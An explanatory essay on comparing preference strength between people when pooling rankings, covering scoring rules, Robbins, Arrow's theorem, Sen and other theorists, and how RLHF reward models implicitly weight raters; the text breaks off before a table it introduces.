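# Interpersonal comparison of preference strength when pooling many raters' rankings

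## What is compared when raters' rankings are pooled?

Pooling rankings means turning several people's orderings of the same options into a single verdict. Elections do this with ballots, committees do it with shortlists, and companies that build AI chatbots do it when they train a system on people's choices between pairs of its answers. The people who supply the rankings are called raters, and the procedure that produces the verdict is called a pooling rule. Social choice theory, which studies such rules, goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of counting votes.

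A ranking records which option a rater prefers but not how strongly, so it cannot show whether one rater's preference for A is stronger than another rater's preference for B. A claim that relates one person's preferences or well-being to another's is an interpersonal comparison. Many twentieth-century economists held that such claims are meaningless. Yet whenever raters disagree, a pooling rule has to weigh some people's preferences against other people's, which requires an assumption about how strong those preferences are.

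### Utility, order and size

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a rater likes better. Suppose Ana ranks A over B over C. The numbers 3, 2, 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 99, 1 and 100, 2, 1. If Ana has revealed only her order, all three sets carry the same information, and the gaps between the numbers are arbitrary. Such information is ordinal, meaning that any other numbers in the same order would represent it equally well.

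Cardinal information also includes the relative size of the differences between one rater's utilities. On a cardinal reading, utilities of 100, 99 and 1 for A, B and C describe someone who barely distinguishes A from B and strongly dislikes C, while 100, 2 and 1 describe someone who wants A and cares little about the rest. The zero and unit of the scale are still arbitrary, so one can multiply all of Ana's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, and they will describe the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zeros and units, but if Tuesday's rise in temperature was twice Monday's on one scale, it was twice Monday's on the other.

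We can rescale each rater's numbers separately, so cardinal information about Ana and about Ben is not enough to compare the two. If Ana's utilities run from 0 to 10 and Ben's from 0 to 100, Ben may care more, or his scale may have a smaller unit. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) sets out the standard test, under which a statement about utilities is meaningful if no relabelling that preserves the information changes whether it is true. With ordinal information, "Ana prefers A to B" is meaningful, but "Ana is better off than Ben under A" is not, because relabelling Ben's numbers alone can change whether it is true.

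### Levels and differences

Interpersonal comparisons can concern levels or differences. Comparing levels means judging who is better off, such as whether Ana is better off under option A than Ben is under option B. Comparing differences means judging who gains or loses more when one option replaces another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the term "unit comparison" for the second kind, because it requires a common unit of measurement but no common zero.

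Changing the scale of one person's utilities can affect two rules differently. Suppose Ana has utility 2 under option A and 1 under option B, while Ben has 10 under A and 14 under B. A rule that favours whoever is worst off chooses A, because Ana is worst off under both options and does better under A. A utilitarian rule, which adds utilities, chooses B, by 15 to 12. If 100 is added to both of Ana's utilities, the first rule switches to B, because Ben is now worst off under both options and does better under B. The utilitarian rule still chooses B, by 115 to 112. If Ana's original utilities are multiplied by 10 instead, the utilitarian rule switches to A, by 30 to 24.

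So a utilitarian doesn't need to compare utility levels between people, but does need a common unit. More precisely, Blackorby and colleagues allow each person's utilities to shift by a different constant but require any multiplier to be the same for everyone. Pooling rules that add up points are similar in this respect, so differences matter most for them.

### Five raters and three options

Take five raters and three options. Three raters, the majority, rank A over B over C. Two raters, the minority, rank B over C over A. A scoring rule gives points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. Let first place earn 1 point, last place 0, and the middle place s, a number from 0 to 1. Count each majority rater once and each minority rater w times. The totals are:

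- A: (3 × 1) + (2w × 0) = 3
- B: (3 × s) + (2w × 1) = 3s + 2w
- C: (3 × 0) + (2w × s) = 2ws

C never wins, since every rater places B above C. B wins exactly when 3s + 2w exceeds 3.

| Middle score s | Minority weight w | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2/3 | A and B tie |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | B |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 3 | 3 | 3/4 | A and B tie |
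| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1/2 | A |

The five rankings are identical in every row, but the winner changes as s passes 1/3 when w is 1, and as w passes 3/4 when s is 1/2. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) defines several real voting rules as scoring rules. With three options, plurality voting corresponds to s = 0, the Borda rule (which spaces successive ranks equally) to s = 1/2, and the veto rule to s = 1.

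The number s is an assumption about spacing, meaning the gaps in value between successive ranks in one rater's ranking. The number w is an assumption about weight, meaning how much one rater's differences count against another's. People often run them together, because both sound like answers to the question of how strong a preference is. But different information would settle them. For a majority rater with utility function u, spacing is a ratio:

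s = [u(B) − u(C)] / [u(A) − u(C)]

Multiplying all of a rater's utilities by 10, or adding 50 to each, does not change s, the spacing of that rater's options. Cardinal information about each rater therefore settles the spacing but not the weight w, which is the ratio of a minority rater's range, from worst option to best, to a majority rater's range. Doubling the minority's utilities doubles w. Even if we knew that each of the five raters placed their middle option exactly halfway between the other two, the verdict would still depend on whether w is above or below 3/4.

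The inequality can be rearranged to show that B wins exactly when 2w > 3(1 − s). If B replaces A, each majority rater loses 1 − s and each minority rater gains w. B therefore wins when each minority rater gains more than one and a half times what each majority rater loses. This condition compares some people's gains with other people's losses, and the rankings don't give the size of either.

### Equal weight is an assumption too

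Setting w = 1 still compares raters' preference strengths, because it assumes that the distance from worst to best is as large for every minority rater as for every majority rater. The rankings provide no evidence for this assumption. All five would be the same if a minority rater regarded A as a disaster while the majority found the three options nearly interchangeable.

A plain majority vote contains a similar assumption. A well-known utilitarian argument for majority rule between two options is that if every voter gets 1 unit of utility from winning and 0 from losing, majority rule produces the largest total. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, this argument presupposes equal stakes, where a voter's stake is the difference in utility between the preferred outcome and the other one. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes vary, majority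 rule maximises total utility if each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake.

In the five-rater case, A beats B by three to two in a straight vote. This is the utilitarian result only if each minority rater's gain from B is not much larger than each majority rater's loss. Scoring all three options with s = 1/2 and w = 1 makes the gain twice the loss, so B wins. Both procedures treat the raters equally, but the vote treats their stakes in the choice between A and B as equal, while the scoring treats their full ranges from worst option to best as equal.

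Equal votes can reasonably be defended without any claim about preference strength, on the ground that nobody's ballot should count for more than anybody else's, however strongly that person feels. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four procedural requirements. One of them is anonymity, the requirement that the result stay the same if voters exchange ballots. On this defence, the verdict is the result of a fair procedure, but it provides no evidence that the raters, taken together, gain more from the winner than from the loser. Anonymity also doesn't determine the spacing, since any value of s treats the raters alike as long as it applies to all of them.

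### Estimating a fact or settling a conflict

What s and w stand for depends on why the rankings are being pooled. Conitzer and Sandholm contrast two views of voting. In the first, the options differ in absolute quality and each vote is a noisy estimate of it, so the purpose of voting is to infer the truth. In the second, voters want different things and vote to reach a compromise that serves their combined welfare.

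Suppose the five raters are ranking three ropes by length. There is a right answer, and at least two of the raters have it wrong. If they also write down lengths in metres and one rater's figures are all double everyone else's, that rater is miscalibrated, and correcting the figures loses nothing of value. The weight given to each rater now represents reliability. The classic result in this area is Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns yes-or-no questions. It shows that if raters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them.

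The spacing between points also takes on a factual meaning, because Conitzer and Sandholm proved that every scoring rule picks the most likely correct winner under some pattern of rater errors. In their construction, the probability that a rater puts the true winner in a given place is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points for that place. If the middle place earns s = 1/2 point, raters put the longest rope first, middle and last with relative odds of 2, about 1.4, and 1. If s = 0, the odds are 2, 1 and 1, so raters who don't put the longest rope first are equally likely to put it in the middle or last. Anyone could check these patterns against ropes of known length. The construction also assumes that all raters are equally accurate, which corresponds to giving the minority's rankings a weight of w = 1. If the minority had better eyesight, that weight should be higher.

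Now suppose that the same five rankings come from neighbours choosing a site for a bus stop. No site is the true one. A neighbour who would have to give up going out if the stop went to A is not mistaken to care more than the others, and rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range would erase a real difference in strength. But a wide range of reported numbers could also come from exaggeration, or from a habit of using the ends of a scale. The numbers alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, so rescaling that is harmless for ropes may, for bus stops, be a substantive decision about whose interests count.

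AI developers face this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a score learned from raters' judgments. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual interface, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a scale with five or eight steps. Developers have often reduced that mark to a win or loss for training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) instead describes a system trained on scores from 1 to 5 that raters gave to responses shown side by side. Both methods produce a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score. Developers commonly fit it to wins and losses with the Bradley–Terry model, which infers gaps between scores from how often one response beats another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object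 that a repaired safety flaw and a polished sentence both enter the data as one "win". Because a single score has to serve every rater, training determines the gaps between scores and how much each rater's preferences count, even if no developer chose them.

It is unclear whether RLHF estimates one underlying truth or aggregates differing preferences. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that the standard method treats conflicting judgments as noisy observations of a single truth. They argue that when raters inherently disagree, fitting a reward model becomes a form of preference aggregation, which builds trade-offs among values into the score.

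Some of the variation is surely noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of responses again after three days and favoured the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and the "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent enough that later tests excluded them. Still, a rater who reverses a choice within three days gives little reason to suspect that their values conflict with anyone else's. Other disagreement is harder to dismiss as noise, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites language research that traces it to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and plural values.

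How developers separate error from disagreement affects the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out highly inconsistent raters and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping a rater sets that rater's weight to zero, so a decision about data quality is also a decision about weight. The paper also describes a case that fits neither purpose well, in which one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. These raters are answering different questions, and no choice of s or w will fix that. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend improving the survey instrument instead.

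## Why did economists reject comparisons of preference strength between people?

The early utilitarians judged policies by the sum of everyone's happiness, so they needed a way to weigh one person's gain against another's. Jeremy Bentham, who founded the doctrine, was uneasy about this and remarked that one might as well add "20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). He kept adding people's happiness together because he thought political reasoning would otherwise come to a halt.

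In 1871 the English economist William Stanley Jevons made the doubt more precise by supposing that one mind is a thousand times as sensitive as another (reprinted in Levy and Peart, *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, 2016). If the difference were "in a like ratio in all directions", nobody could ever discover it. A person who feels everything a thousand times as strongly makes the same choices, because all the competing motives have grown by the same factor. Similarly, w, the minority's weight in the five-rater case, can change without altering any ranking. Jevons thought this was not a problem for economics, since a person's motives compete only with that person's other motives.

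Ten years later, Francis Edgeworth thought that nobody could build a systematic morality without comparing utility between people. He wrote that these comparisons could "no longer be shirked" (quoted in Drakopoulos, 1989, *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). He also believed that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others. If so, dividing income equally might not produce the most happiness, even if everyone gets less happiness from each extra pound.

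### What Robbins argued

The best-known attack on these comparisons came from Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he criticized a popular argument for redistribution. The argument was that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a rich person values it less than a poor person does, and moving money from rich to poor therefore raises total satisfaction, provided production does not suffer. Robbins objected that how one person's valuation changes with income does not tell us how two people's valuations compare. Even if Ana would value a pound less after a pay rise, it does not follow that she values it less than Ben does, though he is poorer.

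Robbins then contrasted two disagreements between economists. If they disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But they can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000 by asking, because A and B may each claim to get more. Each person can observe only their own mind by introspection, and a blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction". If someone from another civilisation insisted that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste, Robbins wrote, we could call the view hateful, but we could neither refute it nor prove our own assumption of equality. He concluded that the comparison is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science.

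Many readers took this as advice to stay out of questions about distribution. Robbins rejected that reading in the preface to the 1935 edition, while repeating that comparing different people's satisfactions involves "judgments of value rather than judgments of fact". In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender" (Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the reply at length). He professed a "provisional utilitarianism" and wanted economists only to state their conclusion conditionally, saying that if people have equal capacities for satisfaction, then the transfer increases welfare. In a passage that Hammond (1991) uses as an epigraph in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Robbins says that the justification for assuming equality is "more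 ethical than scientific", but that economists should make such assumptions and explore what follows.

### Doing without strength altogether

While Robbins was arguing that comparisons were unscientific, John Hicks and Roy Allen were making them seem unnecessary. Their 1934 paper developed the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto's idea that a theory of what people buy needs only the order of their preferences. For example, a shopper has £12 to spend on apples and loaves of bread at £1 each, and her utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of loaves. Her best purchase is six of each, which gives a utility of 36, compared with 35 for five of one and seven of the other. Squaring every utility changes these figures to 1,296 and 1,225, which makes the gap far larger, but she would still buy the same things at these or any other prices. Levy and Peart quote Hicks and Allen as saying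 that observed conduct is enough to construct a scale of preferences, but not to get from there to "a particular utility function".

Jevons doubted that anyone could compare two people's feelings. Hicks and Allen went further and also dropped the size of the gaps within one person's preferences. Applied to the five raters, their theory uses neither the spacing s nor the weight w. It explains what people buy just as well without them.

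Kenneth Arrow extended the approach to collective decisions in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), holding that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Arrow added that measuring the gaps within each person's preferences would not be enough to add them up across people, because the total would still depend on the scale picked for each person. He therefore studied pooling rules that use only orderings, and proved that none meets a short list of modest conditions once there are three or more options. Arrow's reason for leaving strength out differed from Hicks and Allen's. How strongly other people feel does not affect a shopper's choices, but it does seem to matter to whether a group should close a road, so a theory of collective choice needs a separate argument for leaving strength out.

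### Unobservable, evaluative or meaningless?

Robbins said that comparisons of preference strength between people are untestable and normative, and Arrow said that they have no meaning. These are three different claims, with very different consequences for anyone pooling rankings, though later writers often treat them as one position.

Jevons was right that nobody can observe how strong one person's preference is compared with another's if the only evidence is each person's choices among options, because multiplying all of one person's preference strengths by the same positive number would leave that person's choices unchanged. Robbins's case for ruling out all other evidence is weaker. He objected that a blood test is only a test of blood, but a thermometer reading is only the height of a column of mercury, and we treat it as evidence of temperature because we have established a link between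 them. Doctors use injuries and behaviour to judge which of two patients is in more pain. The link is harder to establish for feelings, since nobody can check it directly against another person's experience, but that makes the evidence poor, not worthless.

If relative strength is merely unobserved, w is an unknown quantity, and people often make decisions that depend on unknown quantities. Abba Lerner argued in 1944 that someone who has no idea which people get more satisfaction from income maximises expected total satisfaction by dividing the income equally. Similar reasoning would make w = 1 a sensible guess for raters about whom we know nothing, unless we learned, say, that the majority hardly cared about the outcome.

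Even if nobody can observe how the strength of one person's preferences compares with another's, it does not follow that such comparisons are value judgments. Nobody can find out how many fish were in the Thames on the day Robbins's book came out, but a guess at the number is not an ethical opinion. Robbins's own wording is not always consistent. In the 1932 edition, he wrote that the assumptions behind the redistribution argument can never be verified "whether they are true or false", which suggests that they are one or the other. He also wrote that in our hearts we do not believe people are "equally capable of satisfaction". In the 1935 edition, he changed this to say that we do not regard different people's satisfactions as "equally valuable". The new wording fits his conclusion better because it describes a valuation instead of a belief about people's capacities, but he gave no new argument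 for it.

Robbins defended the separation of economics from ethics with two principles: Max Weber's, that science can advise on means while staying neutral about ends, and David Hume's, that no "ought" follows from an "is". Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, argues that neither has much to do with so strong a conclusion. Hume's principle does support Robbins's narrower claim that even a proof that a policy raises total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to adopt it. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, points out that Robbins treated this judgment about ends as distinct from the comparison of satisfactions.

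The position Robbins took in 1938 still holds. When the evidence runs out and someone must decide, their choice of assumption affects who gains and who loses, so it needs an ethical defence. Raters can still be compared, because running an election or training a chatbot is not pure science. But whoever sets w should be able to explain their choice, including when they set it to 1.

Only the claim that comparisons are meaningless would rule them out. On that view, w has no true value, so no estimate of it could be better than another. Pareto called a sum of different people's satisfactions "an expression which has no meaning", although Drakopoulos notes that Pareto assumed the problem was solved when he discussed distribution in a collectivist society. Murray Rothbard later used the claim against Robbins. His *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) argues that "equal"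 has no meaning without a unit, and since satisfaction has no unit, even an ethical assumption of equal capacity is meaningless. If Rothbard is right, nobody can defend equal votes by saying that voters' preferences are equally strong.

This claim is the broadest of the three and has the weakest support. It appealed to economists in the 1930s partly because of a philosophical doctrine, which few philosophers now accept, that untestable statements are meaningless. The relabelling test in Blackorby and colleagues uses "meaningless" in another sense, but its result depends on which relabellings are permitted. The test proves only that the comparison cannot be derived from the rankings, and it leaves open whether the people who supplied them have preferences of comparable strength.

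### The compensation test

Harrod had challenged Robbins with the example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which removed duties on imported grain, making bread cheaper but hurting landowners. An economist who refuses to compare bread buyers' gains with landowners' losses apparently cannot say that the repeal was good. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed a test meant to avoid this comparison, and Hicks adopted it the same year. A policy passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Scarantino describes this work as the first tangible sign of Robbins's influence on the practice of economics.

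If the winners actually compensate the losers, everyone prefers the result and no comparison is necessary. Kaldor and Hicks required only that the winners be able to pay, and left it to politicians to decide whether they should. This creates a problem when the winners don't pay. Suppose that Ana is rich and Ben is poor, and that a plan to move a bus stop would give Ana a quieter house but leave Ben without a bus. Suppose also that we know their utilities in a common unit, and that the utility each person gets from an extra pound stays constant over the sums involved.

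| | Utility of an extra £1 | Effect of the plan on utility | The same effect in pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | +500 | +£500 |
| Ben | 10 | −2,000 | −£200 |
| Total | | −1,500 | +£300 |

Ana would pay up to £500 for the plan, and £200 would fully compensate Ben. She could give him £300 and both would be better off, so the plan passes. But if she gives him nothing, he loses four times as much utility as she gains. Suppose their wealth were swapped and nothing else changed, including how much each of them cares about the bus stop. An extra pound would then be worth 10 units to Ana and 1 to Ben. Ana would pay only £50, Ben would need £2,000, and the plan would fail.

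The test converts each person's change in utility into pounds by dividing it by the utility a pound gives that person. In the first case, this makes a unit of Ben's utility count a tenth as much as a unit of Ana's. So the test does weight people's utility, and the weights depend on how money is distributed. Hicks hoped that if governments applied the test consistently, most people would come out ahead in the long run. This is plausible if different people lose from each policy, but less so if poor people lose each time because they can't pay much to avoid losing. In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can approve a change and then, once the change has happened, approve reversing it.

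### Harsanyi, Sen and List on whether comparison is possible

John Harsanyi responded to the worry about hidden differences in sensitivity in the same 1955 paper that gave his axiomatic case for adding utilities. He argued that if two people are alike in every observable respect, it is gratuitous to suppose that one of them feels everything a thousand times as strongly. Scientists in other fields don't posit hidden differences without a reason, and he saw no reason to treat this case differently.

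Most people differ in some observable way, and five raters with conflicting rankings certainly do. To compare such people, Harsanyi appealed to shared human psychology. People's tastes differ because of their biology, upbringing and circumstances, but the same general laws connect those causes to tastes in everyone. Someone who knew the laws could work out how satisfied they would be in Ben's position with Ben's history and tastes, do the same for Ana, and compare the two. Disagreements about the answer would then come from ignorance of the facts. The philosopher John Broome objected in 1993 that what causes a preference is different from what the preference is for. People who know exactly why Ana and Ben want what they want can still disagree about whether it is better to be Ana or Ben. Harsanyi's argument is strongest for very similar people, but pooling matters most when raters differ.

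In 1970, Amartya Sen proposed an alternative called partial comparability, which takes a range of plausible exchange rates between people's utilities and accepts a conclusion if it holds at every rate in the range. For example, most people readily agree that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, and they don't need an exact exchange rate to do so. If Nero gained 10 units on his scale and each of 1,000 Romans lost 5 on theirs, the fire would raise total utility only if one of his units were worth more than 500 of theirs.

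In the five-rater case with s = 1/2, for example, option B wins whenever w is above 3/4. Someone confident that w lies between 0.8 and 2 can choose B without a more precise estimate, but someone who can say only that it lies between 0.5 and 2 can't tell which option wins. A follower of Robbins could reply that the answer about Nero expresses moral horror at the fire, not knowledge of anyone's utility. That may be so, but the reply doesn't help anyone who thinks comparisons are meaningless, since they would have to say that the question about Nero has no answer.

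Christian List examined the claim that these comparisons are meaningless in a 2003 paper, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that conflicting translation manuals could fit everything a foreign speaker says and does. List argued that conflicting comparisons of utility could likewise fit all the evidence about two people, even on a generous view of what counts as evidence. The comparisons would then be underdetermined, meaning that the evidence doesn't settle which is correct. They would be indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles it, only if one also assumes that there are no facts beyond the evidence, which is a philosophical assumption that the evidence doesn't establish.

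List also described two ways to settle on one comparison without choosing arbitrarily. One is to give certain situations ethical significance, for example by treating everyone as equally well off when their basic needs are met. The other is to assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable. Both add an assumption that observation alone cannot establish. List therefore agrees with Robbins that the facts don't settle the matter, but disagrees with the economists who inferred that comparison is impossible.

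### Is preference satisfaction the right thing to compare?

The examples of Nero's pleasure and a patient's pain concern how people feel or how well their lives are going. A ranking records preferences, and Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this difference matters a great deal. Pain comes in amounts, so it makes sense to ask who has more. Satisfying a preference only means that the world is the way someone wants it, and a utility function that represents preferences shows their order, not an amount of satisfaction. Hausman thought the best available method was to compare how far each person stands between their own worst and best possible outcomes, but he argued that it gives unacceptable answers about who is better off. A person with modest hopes can be near the top of their range and still have a worse life than someone with grand ambitions who is only halfway up theirs.

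Hausman thought we plainly can compare people's wellbeing, and took this as a reason to deny that wellbeing consists in getting what one prefers. Someone who accepts his argument can agree with Sen about Nero and still reject comparisons between raters' preferences. The problem is worse when raters judge chatbot answers written for other people. A rater may strongly prefer one answer and be no better off if the chatbot gives it, so we couldn't infer the strength of that preference from evidence about the rater's wellbeing.

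### Comparing resources instead of utilities

Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet accept much of the ordinalist case but hold that it still leaves something to compare. In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), they compare people's resources, valued according to each person's own preferences. Suppose Ana earns £30,000 and has chronic back pain, and considers this as good as earning £20,000 in full health. Ben has the same condition and earns £26,000, but he minds the pain less and considers this as good as earning £24,000 in full health. Measured by these equivalent incomes, Ben is better off than Ana, although he earns less.

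The method needs only each person's judgments of which situations are equally good, not utilities, so relabelling either person's utilities changes nothing. But Ana has to rank hypothetical situations, such as full health on a lower income, as well as the options under discussion. The method also requires a reference point. If we compare incomes with back pain instead of incomes in full health, Ana has £30,000 and Ben £26,000, and the order reverses. Fleurbaey and Maniquet use principles of fairness to choose reference points, which is the kind of ethical choice Robbins wanted economists to make openly.

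Applying this to raters who judge texts would require a substitute for income that comes in observable amounts and that every rater wants more of, or every rater wants less of. One candidate is waiting time, since raters could say how many extra seconds they would wait for the answer they prefer. Another is a set of reference answers that differ only in their number of factual errors. Suppose Ana considers answer A as good as the reference answer with one error, and answer B as good as the one with six. Ben considers A as good as the one with four errors, and B as good as the one with two. A rule that gives priority to the worst-off rater would choose A, because the worst result is four errors under A and six under B.

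The ladder has the same weakness as the compensation test. If Ana hardly minds factual errors, it takes many of them to match even a slight dislike of B's tone, so her six errors may represent a weaker preference than Ben's four. Time has the same problem, since a minute matters more to a busy rater than to an idle one. Fleurbaey and Maniquet can at least justify comparing income and health, because people have claims to a fair share of them. Raters judging answers that other people will read are not dividing anything among themselves, so the choice of a ladder would need a different justification.

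## What can rankings alone decide?

When all raters prefer one option to another, their rankings are enough to decide between the two, without comparing preference strength. Economists call the rule that a unanimous preference should prevail the Pareto principle. In the five-rater case, everyone ranks B above C, so replacing C with B gives every rater something they prefer, whatever the spacing s and the weight w. The principle eliminates C but leaves A and B unranked, because the raters disagree about that pair.

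### Majority rule and the Condorcet cycle

Majority rule resolves disagreements by counting raters. It places A above B and A above C by three to two, and B above C by five to nothing, so the group's ranking is A, B, C. The ballots are enough to work this out, but they don't show whether A has the greatest total utility.

Votes on pairs do not always add up to a ranking, however. Condorcet showed this in 1785 with an example that needs only three raters:

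- Ana ranks A over B over C.
- Ben ranks B over C over A.
- Cal ranks C over A over B.

Ana and Cal prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative. In this situation, called a Condorcet cycle, majority preferences don't give the group a coherent ranking even though each rater has one. Total utilities can't form such a cycle, because one of any three numbers is always at least as large as the other two.

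Some patterns of preference rule out cycles. Suppose the options are bus-stop sites along one road, and each neighbour likes a site less the further it is, in either direction, from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority votes among an odd number of such voters always produce a ranking. But someone who must choose a pooling rule before seeing the ballots can't count on preferences following such a pattern.

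### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet, Borda and their successors proposed particular voting methods and examined their properties. Arrow worked in the opposite direction. He wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of rankings that raters might submit.
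- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every rater prefers one option to another, the result places it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options in the result depends only on how each rater ranks those two.

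Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two raters, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority rule meets all of them except social ordering.

One standard proof examines when a group of raters can determine the result. Suppose a group can get A placed above B even when everyone outside it prefers B to A. Let every member rank A over B over C, and let all the outsiders rank B above both A and C. The result places A above B because the group can ensure it, and B above C because everyone agrees. Since the result is a ranking, it must also place A above C. The outsiders could have ranked A and C in either order, so by independence the group can get A placed above C whatever the outsiders think of that pair. Similar arguments show that the group can do the same for every pair of options, which makes it decisive.

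All the raters together form a decisive group, because of unanimity. Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it in two. Give the first part Ana's ranking from the Condorcet cycle, the second part Ben's, and everyone outside the group Cal's. The whole group prefers B to C, so the result places B above C. There are two possibilities for A and C:

- If A is above C, the first part has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers C to A.
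- If A is not above C, then B, which is above C, must also be above A. The second part has prevailed alone, since nobody else prefers B to A.

Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else, so it is decisive on every pair. Repeated splitting eventually leaves a single rater, who is a dictator.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Each step of the proof uses independence to extend the result for a pair of options from one set of ballots to every other set with the same preferences on that pair. Independence is also the condition that excludes preference strength. Under the Borda rule, with s = 1/2 and w = 1, B beats A by 3.5 points to 3 in the five-rater case. Suppose the two minority raters now move C from the middle to last place, ranking B over A over C. Nobody has changed their preference between A and B, but A now wins because it earns 4 points while B still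 earns 3.5.

The Borda rule uses C's position to estimate how strongly raters prefer B to A. It counts the minority raters' preference for B over A as a full point when they place C between the two, and as half a point when they place C last. This is a reasonable guess if people tend to have stronger preferences between options they rank further apart. Independence prevents a rule from using third options to estimate strength, though, as Peter Hammond pointed out in 1987, it is consistent with some preferences being stronger than others.

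*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) reworks an example that Arrow used to defend the condition. Each rater scores three options, giving 1 to their best, 0 to their worst and something in between to the other.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rater 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0 |

B has the highest total. If C drops out, each rater gives 1 to one of the remaining options and 0 to the other, and A wins by 2 to 1. Arrow thought that removing an option everyone ranks last should not change the winner. Independence strictly concerns changes in preferences among a fixed list of options, so Arrow also gave a version in which C stays on the list but rises to tie with each rater's favourite. The totals for A and B again become 2 and 1.

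Lehtinen replies that only the scale has changed. If the original numbers measure how much the raters want each option, then raters 1 and 2 still barely prefer A after C is removed, and B still has the higher total, by 2.8 to 2.5. The raters can no longer express this. On this reading, Arrow's example is an objection to rescaling everyone's numbers whenever the list changes, not to using preference strength. The reply works if the original numbers had a meaning, including a unit that all three raters share, but rankings don't provide such numbers.

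The economist Ian Little made a more general objection in 1952. He wrote that if people's tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and there is no reason to expect the new order to resemble the old one in any particular respect. Someone who will use a rule only once, on one set of ballots, can agree with him. Adopting a rule in advance gives people more reason to care how its results would vary with the ballots, but they could still impose weaker conditions than Arrow did. In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, Maskin (2024) argues that Arrow's independence condition is unjustifiably strong, and that the impossibility disappears if we modify that condition and add May's conditions for majority rule and a weak consistency condition.

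### Sen's framework

Arrow's rules use neither the spacing of each rater's options nor any comparison between raters, so we can't tell from his theorem which omission causes the impossibility. In 1970 Sen separated the two by starting with rules that use numerical utilities, then limiting how much of the numerical information a rule may use. If the available information permits a certain rescaling of the utilities, the rule must produce the same result before and after it. The more rescalings the information permits, the fewer rules can meet this requirement.

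If we can apply a different increasing transformation to each rater's utilities, only the order of each rater's options is meaningful, as in Arrow's theorem. Cardinal utilities also fix the relative sizes of the gaps between a rater's options, but we can still choose a separate unit and zero for each rater. Sen restated Arrow's independence condition so that the collective ranking of two options may depend only on the raters' utilities for those two. He proved that, even with cardinal utilities, a rule that meets this condition and respects unanimity still has a dictator.

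Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short argument that when only two options are considered, a rater's utilities carry no more information than her ranking. Suppose Ana's utility is 10 for A and 9 for B. Multiplying by 99 and subtracting 890 turns these into 100 and 1, which widens the gap from 1 to 99. A similar rescaling could produce any other two numbers in the same order, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Ana's gap between A and B becomes informative only when we compare it with another of her gaps, which requires a third option. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, observes that independence forbids this comparison.

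### Which rules each kind of information allows

Later theorists worked out which rules become available when raters' utilities are comparable in some respect. The table combines results from Blackorby and Bossert with results from d'Aspremont and Gevers's *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002). Every row assumes that there are at least three options, that the rule ranks them whatever the raters' utilities are, that its ranking of any two options depends only on the raters' utilities for those two, and that two options tie if each rater's utility is the same for both.

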